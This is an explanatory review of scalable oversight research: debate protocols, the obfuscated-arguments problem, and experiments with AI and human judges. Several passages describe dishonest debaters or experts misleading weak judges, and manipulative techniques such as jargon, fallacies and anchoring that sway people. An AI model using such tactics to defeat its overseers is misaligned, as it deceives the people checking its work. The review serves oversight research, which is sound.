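A counting problem shows how a judge could supervise debaters who know far more than the judge does. There are 25 prime numbers up to 100, but suppose Alice claims there are 26. She must also say how many lie between 1 and 50 and how many between 51 and 100. The true counts are 15 and 10, so at least one of hers is wrong. Bob points to a half she got wrong, Alice splits it again, and after at most seven splits they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to check whether that number is prime. For the primes up to a billion, about thirty splits would be enough.

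Irving and colleagues generalise this with a proof about idealised debaters. A judge limited to quick calculations can confirm an answer alone if it comes with a short proof. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class believed to be much larger, which includes finding the best move in a game of Go with a limit on turns. Irving and colleagues present this as an analogy, since real debaters aren't perfect and real judges aren't algorithms.

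### Flaws that neither side can find

In the counting problem, Bob has to know which half contains the lie. The idealised proof guarantees this by giving both debaters unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removes that assumption with rules under which an honest debater needs only a manageable amount of computation, even against an opponent who uses vastly more. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that a person could check. For a large program, that would mean documenting how and why every part works, and debate would lose much of the brevity that made it attractive.

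If the debaters don't write everything out, a dishonest one can exploit the gaps. Barnes and Christiano reported this problem in *Debate update* in 2020, after trying debate with human debaters and judges. They called it the obfuscated arguments problem, in which an argument contains a fatal error that is very hard to locate.

Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime when it is in fact the product of two large primes. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains one. A quick mathematical test tells Bob that the number isn't prime, so he knows that Alice has made a false claim about one of the ranges. But finding out which one means factoring the number, and nobody knows a fast way to do that. Alice may not know where the factor is either. (A judge who knew the test could just run it, so the example stands in for questions where the judge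 has no such shortcut.)

The judge now has no good rule for picking a winner. If Alice wins whenever Bob can't locate an error, she can win with false arguments. But if Bob can win by saying there must be an error somewhere, he can defeat any true argument that is too long to check. So the premise that lies are easier to refute than to tell fails for some questions, even when the honest debater knows the right answer.

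### Letting the critic be unsure

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), Alice, the "prover", still breaks her argument into smaller claims. Bob, the "estimator", now gives a probability for her answer and then for each smaller claim, instead of having to find the false one. Alice picks a claim where she thinks his probability is wrong, says whether it is too high or too low, and breaks that claim down further. At each step, she gains if Bob's new probabilities for the parts of a claim imply that his earlier probability for it was wrong in the direction she predicted, and loses if they imply the opposite. In the last round, human judgment replaces Bob's estimates.

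In the factoring example, suppose exactly one of Alice's ten ranges contains a factor. Bob says that one of them does but doesn't know which, so he gives each range a 90 percent chance of containing no factor. Alice can expect to gain by disputing these estimates only if she knows where the factor is. If she picks a range at random and says that 90 percent is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 the other time. Her average gain is zero, and Bob's low estimate for her original answer still counts against her.

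Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always find probabilities that work this well on average, using only a limited amount of computation more than Alice. Alice then no longer benefits from obfuscation. But Bob can use the same tactic against an honest argument. Suppose Alice has a correct proof with 100 steps, and Bob gives each step a 1 percent chance of being wrong. Each estimate is almost right, but if he also says that no two errors ever occur together, his estimates imply that the proof is certain to contain an error.

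The guarantee for honest provers therefore covers only "stable" arguments. An argument is stable with parameter ρ if, whenever each smaller claim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong. For the 100-step proof, ρ is 100. Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast the proof with the claim that most studies find a drug effective, when two thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is only 4, however many studies there are.

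The protocol rejects a true answer if the only argument Alice can find for it is unstable. This is safer than accepting a false answer, but it rules out many mathematical proofs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a computer check the mathematical parts and using debate for the rest. Bob's computation also grows exponentially with the number of claims per step, so Alice has to split her argument into only a few claims at each step.

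Three additional authors found an error in the proof's definition of stability and fixed it for the July 2026 version. The proof now shows that the rules reward correct answers on average, but it doesn't guarantee that the judge gets every case right. It also doesn't address systematic errors in the final human judgments, and nobody has yet shown that language models trained under these rules behave as the theory predicts.

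### Can a weak judge follow the argument?

Irving and colleagues had doubts about human judges from the start, because people tend to accept arguments for what they already believe and may reject a point on which both debaters agree. A debate also follows only one line of argument, while some questions depend on many pieces of weak evidence.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested AI judges on arguments from AI debaters and consultants. Gemini Pro 1.5 played the debaters and consultants. The judges were Gemini Pro 1.5 and three weaker models: Gemini Pro 1.0, GPT-3.5 and Gemma 7B. The judges answered 128 two-option questions from each of nine datasets.

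When the researchers assigned which answers to defend, judges were more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy on every type of task. Consultancy is a weak baseline, because a consultant who must defend the wrong answer half the time gives the judge little useful information. A harder test is whether judges are more accurate after a debate than when they answer alone.

On three of the datasets, the debaters could read and quote from an article that the judge couldn't see, and a tool confirmed that the quotations were real. Every judge except Gemma 7B was more accurate with debate than when guessing unaided. But all of the judges were more accurate when they read the article themselves than when they relied on debate. The debaters were useful because they had information that the judge lacked, which is a different advantage from being better at reasoning.

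When judge and debaters saw the same text, on questions about mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge, the benefit mostly disappeared:

| Judge | Accuracy after a debate, compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Lower |
| GPT-3.5 | Higher |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | No significant difference |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 (same model as the debaters) | Lower |

Kenton and colleagues consider the two middle rows the most informative, because Gemma 7B was probably too weak to make use of a debate and Gemini Pro 1.5 was no weaker than the debaters. Neither extra rounds of argument nor choosing the most persuasive of four candidate arguments made a significant difference.

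Debate looked better when the stronger model could choose its answer. In open consultancy, judges tended to go along with the consultant whether it was right or wrong. In open debate, they caught far more of the wrong answers but also rejected more of the right ones. On the questions without a hidden article or image, the stronger model's own choice was right 84 percent of the time, so a small loss on right answers could cancel a large gain on wrong ones. In an invented example of 100 questions, losing 3 points of accuracy on the 84 where the model chose correctly would roughly cancel a gain of 16 points on the other 16.

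These results show that a weak judge doesn't reliably benefit from the ability of two strong debaters. They don't show how a person would have judged the same arguments. The models are also old now, and nobody had trained them to debate or judge debates.

### Most of the benefit came from one objection

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, asked when debate does work. The judge again saw everything the debaters saw, but the second debater was a critic, free to agree or disagree with the first model's answer. The first model, the proposer, wrote a solution to a programming problem from CodeContests+ or a visual logic puzzle from ARC-AGI-2, and the judge had to say whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, open consultancy, the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

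They measured the judge's performance with macro-F1, which averages separate scores for recognising correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge that approves everything does badly.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate over consultancy (macro-F1 points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 |
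| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 |

The last two results are indistinguishable from zero. The gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt, mainly because the judge then did better without a critic. Where debate helped, the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the number of correct solutions they rejected changed little.

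Unlike the other pairs, those that benefited had a critic that was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and a judge that checked the critic's objections for itself. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's less technical account of the study, gives an example of each outcome.

In the successful case, a program had to build a tree (a branching structure of connected points) whose subtree sizes added up to a requested total. The proposer's program failed to reject some impossible requests. Without a critic, the judge checked the program against the sample inputs, found that it worked and accepted it. The critic pointed out that the smallest possible total for n points is 2n − 1, and gave an example that the program handled wrongly. With three points the minimum is 5, so the program should have rejected a requested total of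 3. The judge worked out the minimum again, traced the example through the program and rejected the program.

In the unsuccessful case, the critic correctly said that a program gave the wrong output when its input was zero. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, wrote a table of checks that included zero, but in that row it cited a special rule that the program didn't contain. It then dismissed the objection with high confidence. This fit a pattern in which gpt-oss-20B did less of its own checking when there was a critic. It had checked for itself in 67 to 82 percent of its correct verdicts in consultancy, but in only 16 to 31 percent of its correct verdicts with a critic.

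Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first message. When Elasky and colleagues removed the later rebuttals, the judges that had benefited gave the same verdict as before on 94 to 99 percent of solutions. On the programming problems, replacing the critic with a second independent consultant didn't produce the same gain for the larger Qwen pair. A single critique, much like those that helped human raters find flaws, is therefore an alternative to a full debate that takes less computation.

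Five pairs of models is a small sample, and the three that benefited were also the most capable, so general ability could explain part of the pattern. Rebuttals may also matter more in other settings. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which used debate to train models, an extra rebuttal helped more when the judge was weaker. Still, the programming example supports a modest version of the second premise of the argument for debate, that a weak judge can follow a stronger critic's argument on the decisive point if the critic reduces it to something the judge can check and the judge does check it.

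### Settling the disagreement before the judge rules

A judge who can't check the decisive point might do better to let the experts resolve their disagreement together. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose a procedure for this, based on methods that human mediators use. The experts look for the "crux", the premise or step that their disagreement depends on, and either expert may change its position.

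One of their examples asks how to make 24 from the numbers 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each once. GPT-4o answers 3 × 7 + 3, and Claude Sonnet 4 answers (3 + 3/7) × 7. Both equal 24, so the crux is whether GPT-4o's answer follows the rules. It doesn't, because it uses only one 7.

In Disagreement Resolution, two AI experts answer a multiple-choice question independently. If they disagree, each reads the other's answer and reasoning, lists every point of conflict and says who has the stronger argument on each. Each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's, and rates its confidence as low, medium or high. They stop when they agree or after five rounds. If both switch answers in the same round, they still disagree, so they continue. An AI judge then gives the final verdict and may overrule them even if they agree.

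Jiang and colleagues tested two pairs of experts, GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4 and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking. The judges were two weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. The researchers took questions from three difficult tests, GPQA, SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, and kept only those on which exactly one expert was right at the start. This left 620 questions across the two pairs.

| Average accuracy | GPT-4o and Claude | GLM and Kimi | Overall |
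|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Judge after a debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Judge with two independent opinions | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Judge after Disagreement Resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Stronger expert's first answer | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Disagreement Resolution beat debate in ten of the twelve combinations of experts, judge and test, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. The headline gain of 12.9 points is over a weak baseline. On every question, one of the two experts was right, so choosing between them at random would have scored 50 percent, slightly more than judges scored after a debate. The debaters had at most 150 words per argument, which may not have been enough for graduate-level science.

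Two independent opinions, which Jiang and colleagues call double consultancy, are a better comparison. Disagreement Resolution scored 13.0 points higher than double consultancy for GLM and Kimi, but 2.8 points lower for GPT-4o and Claude. A supervisor who always accepted the stronger expert's first answer would have scored 64.6 percent, more than the judges scored with any of the procedures.

That shortcut requires reference labels. To separate the effect of the procedure from the strength of one expert, Jiang and colleagues also dropped questions at random until each expert was right about half the time. Disagreement Resolution then beat debate in eleven of twelve combinations. It averaged about 59 percent across the twelve, compared with 50 percent for always trusting the same expert. The average was 54 percent for GPT-4o and Claude and 64 percent for GLM and Kimi. This is the best evidence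 for the method, because it suggests that the experts often recognised the better argument rather than just deferring to whichever of them was usually right.

### The judge who always agrees

The 62.1 percent is hard to credit to the judges. The experts reached agreement in at least 96 percent of cases. When they did, GPT-4o-mini accepted their answer 363 times out of 365 for one pair and 242 times out of 242 for the other, even though its instructions allowed it to overrule them. Jiang and colleagues express the judge's accuracy roughly as

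accuracy ≈ P(experts agree on the right answer) + P(experts still disagree) × P(judge then picks the right one)

The second term was close to zero, so the score mostly measured how often the experts persuaded each other of the right answer. Removing the judge would have changed almost nothing. This lack of dependence on the judge is useful if the judge is too weak to contribute, but it means the experiment didn't test whether a weak judge can verify an agreement between experts.

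Disagreement Resolution did better than debate only for the weakest judges. Jiang and colleagues added GPT-4 as a judge for the GPT-4o and Claude pair, then ranked the three judges on each test by how well they did alone. Disagreement Resolution beat debate by 6.3 points for the lowest-ranked judges but trailed it by 3.7 and 2.8 points for the other two ranks.

### Agreement traps

Jiang and colleagues use the term "agreement trap" for cases in which both experts settle on the wrong answer. For their experiment, they kept only questions on which one expert began with the right answer, so in every trap that expert had abandoned the right answer.

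The worst results came from GPT-4o and Claude on Humanity's Last Exam. Claude was right at first on 63.6 percent of the questions, but judges scored only about 38 percent after Disagreement Resolution, while judges who read the two opinions separately scored 57 to 58 percent. Since the two models nearly always reached agreement and the judge nearly always accepted it, the models must have agreed on a wrong answer for about six questions in ten.

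Part of the problem was how readily these experts changed their answers. Across the three tests, GPT-4o adopted the other expert's answer in 86 percent of its turns, and Claude did so in 46 percent. GPT-4o switched from a wrong answer to a right one more often than the reverse, but Claude more often switched from right to wrong. Telling the experts to be more or less agreeable hardly affected accuracy on GPQA, so there may not be an easy fix.

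The experts' stated confidence gave little warning of wrong answers. Jiang and colleagues converted low, medium and high confidence to 25, 50 and 75 percent and measured the squared difference between that number and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). An expert that always said "high" would score about 0.06 on its right answers and 0.56 on its wrong ones. GLM-4.6 scored about 0.07 and 0.54, so it was usually highly confident whether it was right or wrong. Jiang and colleagues attribute the method's success partly to good calibration, but scores calculated separately for right and wrong answers can't distinguish a calibrated expert from one that is always highly confident.

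Traps would be more common in practice, because two experts who disagree may both be wrong. If neither was right in a third of disagreements, and they never found the right answer together in those cases, the 62 percent would fall to about 41 percent. The stronger expert's accuracy would fall in the same proportion, but a supervisor who looked at the original answers would at least see that the experts had disagreed.

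### When to keep a disagreement open

If the judge can check the disputed point, resolving the disagreement first helps little. It can even do harm. If the evaluator that objected to the 60 percent figure gives way before the editor rules, the editor no longer sees the objection. When the critic succeeded in Elasky and colleagues' experiment, it gave the judge something specific to test. A supervisor can find out in advance whether this will work by trying some cases with known answers and reading the judge's reasoning to see whether the judge tests objections or only repeats them.

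Debate is also safer than joint resolution when one of the experts might be dishonest. Jiang and colleagues assume that both experts follow their instructions and reason reliably, and they acknowledge that a dishonest expert would undermine either procedure. But in a debate, the other expert still has the job of objecting. If the experts are rewarded for agreeing, a persuasive dishonest expert can talk the other out of the only objection before the judge hears it.

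Letting the experts settle their disagreement makes more sense when the judge can't check its crux even after the experts have identified it. The supervisor then needs evidence that this particular pair moves towards the truth more often than away from it. GLM and Kimi did, while GPT-4o and Claude did on GPQA but not on Humanity's Last Exam. A test on labelled cases should compare the experts' joint answer with the stronger expert's first answer and with the answer of a judge who reads both opinions separately, since both alternatives take less computation.

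The experts could also look for the crux of their disagreement without having to agree, though Jiang and colleagues didn't test this separately. The judge would get a narrower question and still know that the experts disagreed about it. If the supervisor does ask for a joint answer, it is worth keeping the experts' original answers to see where they first disagreed. Those cases are better candidates for a human check than cases where the experts agreed from the start.

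## From AI judges to human judges in oversight experiments

In the experiments by Kenton and colleagues and by Jiang and colleagues, weaker AI models judged the arguments of stronger ones. The weaker models stood in for people supervising an AI that knows more than they do.

An AI judge isn't always a stand-in for a human. Elasky and colleagues tested debate mainly as a way for one model to supply another's training rewards, and *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* used an AI judge for the same purpose. Results about AI judges apply directly if a developer plans to leave the judging to an AI, but a developer who wants to use them to help people judge has to assume that what helped a weak model will also help a person.

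### Why researchers use AI judges

Human judges are slow and expensive. The human experiments in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) took over a thousand hours of judges' time. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) analysed 507 decisions by people and more than 75,000 by AI judges.

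An AI judge also starts each case with no memory of the last one, so researchers can give it the same question alone, with a consultant and with a debate, then repeat the debate with the speakers in the opposite order. A person who has judged one question about a story already knows something about that story, so Khan and colleagues used each story only once with their human judges. Researchers can also control how weak an AI judge is by choosing the size of the model.

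Experiments with AI judges can be useful even when AI and human judges differ in accuracy. An AI judge might score 20 points lower than people do, but if both are more accurate with debate than with consultancy, the experiment still identifies the better method. The results would be misleading if a method helped one kind of judge and not the other.

People hold beliefs before they read an argument. Recchia and colleagues found that people's confidence in a wrong answer can rise as they research it. Researchers can instruct a model to hold a belief, but following an instruction may be quite different from giving up an opinion.

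AI and human judges also have different background information. An AI judge's training data may have included the disputed facts, in which case it can pick the right side without any information from the debate. The editor of the health website may know how readers misunderstood last month's article about strokes, which is information no model has been given.

Human judges get tired, and a rater on the fortieth debate of the day may read less carefully. The human experiments show little about this effect because many of them kept the work short. Carro and colleagues' participants, for example, each judged a single debate, with speeches of at most 100 words.

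Style can sway both AI and human judges, though not necessarily in the same way. Khan and colleagues found that AI judges were strongly biased by the order and length of arguments, so they ran each debate in both orders and capped its length. *Debatable Intelligence* (2025) compared AI and human judges on more than 600 debate speeches. Larger models came close to individual people's judgments in some respects but differed substantially from people in how they judged overall.

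### Judging a story without reading it

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues used human judges in every experiment and human debaters in the main one. Of the 19 participants, 12 were undergraduates on New York University's debate team. Two debaters read a science fiction story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge couldn't see the story, but each debater could quote up to 250 characters of it per turn, and the software marked these quotations as genuine.

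After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and chose whether to continue. The judge's score was

score = log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the final probability on the right answer and t is the number of times the judge asked for another round. A judge who is 80 percent sure of the right answer after two extra rounds scores about −0.42. One who is 80 percent sure of the wrong answer scores about −2.42. Judges do best under this rule by reporting their real confidence and stopping when another round would teach them little.

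Judges were right 84 percent of the time after a debate and 74 percent after a consultancy with an assigned answer. In 91 percent of debates, their first estimate was between 45 and 55 percent, so they started with almost no idea which answer was right. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate lost its advantage: judges were right 78 percent of the time after a debate and 80 percent after a consultancy.

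Debate therefore had better results, and consultancy worse ones, when the arguers were more skilled, as people were in 2023. The judges' mistakes suggest why. In 46 percent of the wrong verdicts in human debates, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence, which a better debater would do less often. In 52 percent of the wrong verdicts in human consultancies, the consultant had obscured the evidence, which a better consultant would do more often.

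The experiment had some favourable conditions. Six participants belonged to the research team, and judges learned the right answer after each debate. The researchers added the consultancies and the AI debaters partway through, so the comparisons weren't perfectly controlled.

Khan and colleagues tested both AI and human judges on questions from the same collection of stories. GPT-4-Turbo played the debaters and consultants, and a second step picked the most persuasive of 16 drafts. For the human judges, they recruited and trained 30 people and kept 21. They chose them for their agreement with other judges and the quality of their explanations, to avoid selecting people who happened to know the answers.

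| Help for the judge | AI judge | Human judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

The methods ranked in the same order for the AI judge and for people. Using debate instead of consultancy also cut errors by nearly half for both, from 46 to 24 percent for the AI judge and from 22 to 12 percent for people. But consultancy raised the AI judge's accuracy by only 6 points, compared with 18 for people, so a researcher who tested only AI judges would have concluded that a single adviser helps very little.

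Khan and colleagues also found that more persuasive debaters made AI judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. Michael and colleagues had seen the same pattern with human judges, though they compared only two levels of skill.

### Debates about code for people who can't program

In both story experiments, the debaters' advantage was that they could read a text the judge couldn't see. Future systems may instead understand things that a supervisor doesn't, even when the supervisor can see all the same information. Researchers at New York University tried to create that situation by having people with no programming experience judge debates about code.

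The judge saw a short function, an input and two possible outputs, and had to decide which output the function would produce. Each of two pilots had five judges, who together completed ten debates and ten consultancies. The judges could search the web but visited fewer than one site on average.

In the first pilot, GPT-4 Turbo argued about easy problems and couldn't make a competent case for the wrong output. In the second, Claude 3 Opus argued about harder problems and made too many mistakes when arguing either side. Claude also refused to help when the prompt hinted at misleading anyone, so the researchers had to remove those instructions. They gave the dishonest side a doctored record of the program's steps, but it still made obvious errors.

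The researchers dropped the project in this form. Debate is meant to protect judges from a persuasive expert who argues for something false, but the judges did so well with a single consultant that this danger was missing from the experiment, so the researchers didn't count the result against debate. Anyone planning a similar test can run a few consultancies first to see whether a dishonest consultant misleads people.

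### Judges who already have an opinion

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used claims about COVID-19 because people have prior beliefs about them, which they don't have about an obscure science fiction story. The 68 participants, who held either mainstream or sceptical views, judged claims in 448 debates and 448 consultancies with GPT-4o.

Debate beat consultancy by 15.2 points for people with mainstream views and 4.7 points for sceptics, though the difference between these gains may be due to chance (p = 0.13). The conference abstract reports an advantage of 4 to 10 percent across COVID-19 and climate claims, but the full text describes tests of the climate claims with AI judges only, so the human evidence is clear only for COVID-19.

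Rahman and colleagues also gave GPT-4o personas that matched their participants' age, education, politics and beliefs about COVID-19, among other traits. In some debates, the debaters knew the persona and could adapt to it.

| Judge | Accuracy after a debate |
|---|---|
| People | 70.1% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 69.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no persona | 70.7% |
| GPT-4o with a persona the debaters didn't know | 77.3% |
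| GPT-4o with a persona the debaters knew | 78.5% |

Debate beat consultancy for every kind of judge here, so the AI judges again ranked the methods in the same order as the human judges. Their individual verdicts matched much less closely. GPT-4o without a persona was as accurate as people, but it gave the same verdict as the human judge on only 67.9 percent of claims. Two judges with those accuracies and unrelated errors would agree on about 58 percent.

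Personas raised GPT-4o's agreement with people from 52.2 to 64.7 percent in consultancies. In debates, they made GPT-4o more accurate, but its agreement with the people it was imitating fell to 66.1 percent. Rahman and colleagues see promise in persona-based judges as supervisors. But a judge meant to predict how people will respond to a debate should also make the mistakes people make, and GPT-4o's score, 8 points above theirs, suggests that it doesn't.

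### When people gained and most models didn't

Carro and colleagues tested people and AI judges on little-known scientific and technological developments, with no hidden text. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides. Because such models tend towards the truth and might agree with each other, each debater had to keep to a consistent general position. For example, one debater's case might imply that supersonic passenger aircraft had once been in service, and the other's that they had never existed. About half of the judges in each condition began with the false general belief.

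People chose the right statement 41.3 percent of the time before reading a debate and 57.6 percent afterwards, a statistically significant gain. After a consultancy, accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent. Comparing these changes overstates the evidence for debate, because the debate group happened to start lower and finished only about 9 points ahead of the consultancy group, a gap that could easily be chance with roughly a hundred people per condition. In two other groups that read a debate before discussing it, accuracy rose from 52.0 to 63.0 percent and from 50.5 to 54.3 percent, but neither gain was significant. None of the three debate groups ended far above the 50 percent expected from guessing.

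AI judges without an assigned belief started much higher, because they probably knew many of the facts already:

| AI judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were significant. Someone who had tested debate with Claude or Gemma alone might have abandoned a method that seems to help people.

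To make the AI judges more like the human ones, Carro and colleagues assigned them true or false general beliefs. When assigned a false belief, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the right statement 13.1 percent of the time before the debate and 8.1 percent after it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5 to 20.2 percent. The researchers had told the models to answer from the assigned perspective but to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons, and they acknowledge that models may have interpreted these instructions as contradictory. Claude's drop in accuracy may therefore reflect how it handled the instructions rather than how well debate corrects a mistaken judge.

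Discussing a debate didn't make people more accurate (63.0 percent before the discussion, 62.2 after). Similarly, requiring three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to reach consensus lowered their accuracy from 49.0 to 44.0 percent. Combining people's separate votes, weighted by confidence, gave the best human result (65.3 percent), but the same method produced no significant gain for the AI judges.

### Arguments that exploit style

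In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) used AI judges to decide what to test on people. They generated debates about four detective stories with known culprits. In each manipulated debate, one side used a questionable technique: extra length, jargon, logical fallacies, or anchoring, which exploits people's tendency to rely on the first thing they hear. Sometimes that side accused the culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect, so the researchers could separate the effect of the technique from the effect of being right.

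Six AI models then judged every debate. The researchers kept a manipulated debate if at least one model moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away, and otherwise generated a new one. This left 64 manipulated debates and 4 ordinary ones. Each of 369 people then judged one debate.

The techniques shifted people's verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval of 2.9 to 14.2. The estimates for the separate techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was significant on its own. Only 30 percent of participants could identify afterwards which side had used the techniques. Those participants had chosen that side 48 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for everyone else.

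A weakness the researchers first found in models also appeared in people. The design can't show how closely the weakness in people matches the one in models, because no person saw the debates that had failed to sway a model, some of which might have fooled people.

Liu and colleagues also report that people were right 63 percent of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41 percent when it spoke second. But the honest side always spoke first in two of the mystery stories and always second in the other two, so the difference could mean that the stories in which it spoke first were easier.

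### Plans for testing on people

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, has set out a programme of research on systematic human error. Its *Cognitive Science* agenda covers how to combine the judgments of raters who know less than the model, and who may have help from weaker AI systems, so that training on those judgments still produces good outputs. Its questions include whether to give confident raters more weight, whether raters should confer, how long they should take and what they should ask the model. Carro and colleagues' results tentatively favour giving confident raters more weight and not relying on discussion.

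A second part of the agenda is to run whole oversight procedures with people, starting with small trials because earlier human experiments exposed flaws in the rules. Barnes and Christiano found that debaters could win by using ambiguous language. To fix this, they added cross-examination, which lets a debater question an earlier version of the opponent, from before it had reason to change what it meant. Later human experiments, such as the one by Michael and colleagues, didn't include cross-examination. Human debaters can't fully reproduce it, since nobody can restore a person's earlier state of mind.

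Another approach is to build better stand-ins for human judges. *A Data Blueprint for Adjudicating AI Debate*, by Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, proposes recording the full exchange, the evidence each side used, and the human judge's verdict and reasons. Researchers could use these records to model how people judge, find the features that mislead them, and train debaters to cope with realistic judges.

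*Can we trust the judge?*, an essay by a cognitive neuroscientist, suggests having judges rate each claim in a debate as well as choosing a winner. Researchers could then calculate a measure from psychology called d′ (d-prime):

d′ = z(share of true claims accepted) − z(share of false claims accepted)

Here z converts a share into its position on a normal curve, so that 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes about 1. Suppose a person accepts 80 percent of true claims and 40 percent of false ones, while an AI judge accepts 60 percent and 20 percent. Both have a d′ of about 1.1, so they are equally good at telling true from false, but the person is more lenient. An AI stand-in that matches a person's d′ could still be unsuitable for testing a method meant to stop people from accepting false claims.

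Researchers will still need to test people, and the required sample sizes limit how many methods they can compare. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 78 to 88 percent at the usual significance level, a study needs about 220 independent judgments per method. Detecting a rise from 80 to 85 percent takes about 900. Comparing forty versions of a debate procedure at 900 judgments each would take 36,000 human judgments, so it makes sense to use AI judges first to reduce the number of versions tested on people.

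A staged design should also send people a few of the methods that the AI judges rejected. If AI judges rank forty versions and people try only the best four, nobody learns whether the other thirty-six would have suited people better. Adding four of the rejected versions at random would give a rough check on the ranking, but people would have to test twice as many versions. The AI judges should come from several developers and cover a range of ability, since Carro and colleagues would have reached opposite conclusions about debate if they had used only GPT-5.2 or only Gemma as the judge.

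### Methods still waiting for human judges

The best-supported finding to carry over from AI judges to human judges is that debate works better than consultancy when skilled debaters can quote from a text the judge hasn't read. There is less evidence that debate helps people who could have known the answer themselves, and it comes from lay people judging factual claims.

Several newer methods have had little or no testing with people. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' prover-estimator debate is on UK AISI's list of procedures to try with human participants. The people in Rahman and colleagues' study never faced debaters who knew their beliefs, although GPT-4o did slightly better in that condition. Liu and colleagues instructed their debaters to use particular techniques, so their study doesn't show what a model would do if training rewarded it for persuading human judges.

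Jiang and colleagues tested Disagreement Resolution only on AI judges. People might be more willing than GPT-4o-mini was to question the experts' joint answer, which would help when the experts had agreed on a mistake but hurt when they were right. Or people might find agreement between two experts more convincing than either expert alone. A human trial could distinguish these possibilities by including joint answers known to be wrong and counting how many of those answers people reject.

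## Passing doubtful cases from AI evaluators to people

Few organisations can pay people to judge every output, even with AI help. A supervisor can let AI evaluators settle the cases that look clear and send the rest to people. Routing is the rule that determines which cases an AI evaluator settles and which go to a person or another model. Coverage is the share of cases the AI evaluator settles itself. If the editor of the health website has 1,000 AI-written summaries and an evaluator settles 850 of them, coverage is 85 percent and people have 150 left to judge.

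### Signs that a verdict is doubtful

The supervisor has to spot doubtful verdicts without knowing the right answers. One common sign is that different evaluators disagree. *How Compliant Are GitHub Actions Workflows?* (Abrokwah and Ghaleb, 2026) used this sign when checking 95 configuration files for automated software builds against a list of 30 good practices, a total of 2,850 questions. Four small open-weight models answered each question. If at least three gave the same answer, the researchers accepted it. Otherwise GPT-5 tried to settle the question, and a person answered any that remained. This cut manual checking by 81 percent, and the final answers matched expert judgment 87 percent of the time.

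The other common sign of a doubtful case is that the same evaluator gives different verdicts on it. A supervisor can run the evaluator several times, perhaps with different examples in the prompt, and count how often the verdicts match. This requires only one model, but it finds only the cases where that model's verdicts vary. Im's AI judge of airline and retail conversations gave the same verdict twice on 98 percent of them but matched people's verdicts on only 58 percent.

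An AI evaluator's stated confidence is simple to collect, but it may not show which cases a person should check. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, tested this with GPT-5.6 Terra in a small study for the company Composo AI. The model read descriptions of 500 three-sided dice and predicted how 100 rolls of each would fall. Its stated confidence averaged 91 out of 100 when the description gave no information about the die, less than 1 when it gave only a weak hint, and 15 when it allowed an almost perfect prediction. Choosing the least confident predictions for checking worked no better than choosing at random.

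### When people improve the result

Routing changes only the verdicts on the cases that people receive, so the effect on overall accuracy is

gain = share of cases passed on × (people's accuracy on those cases − the AI's accuracy on those cases)

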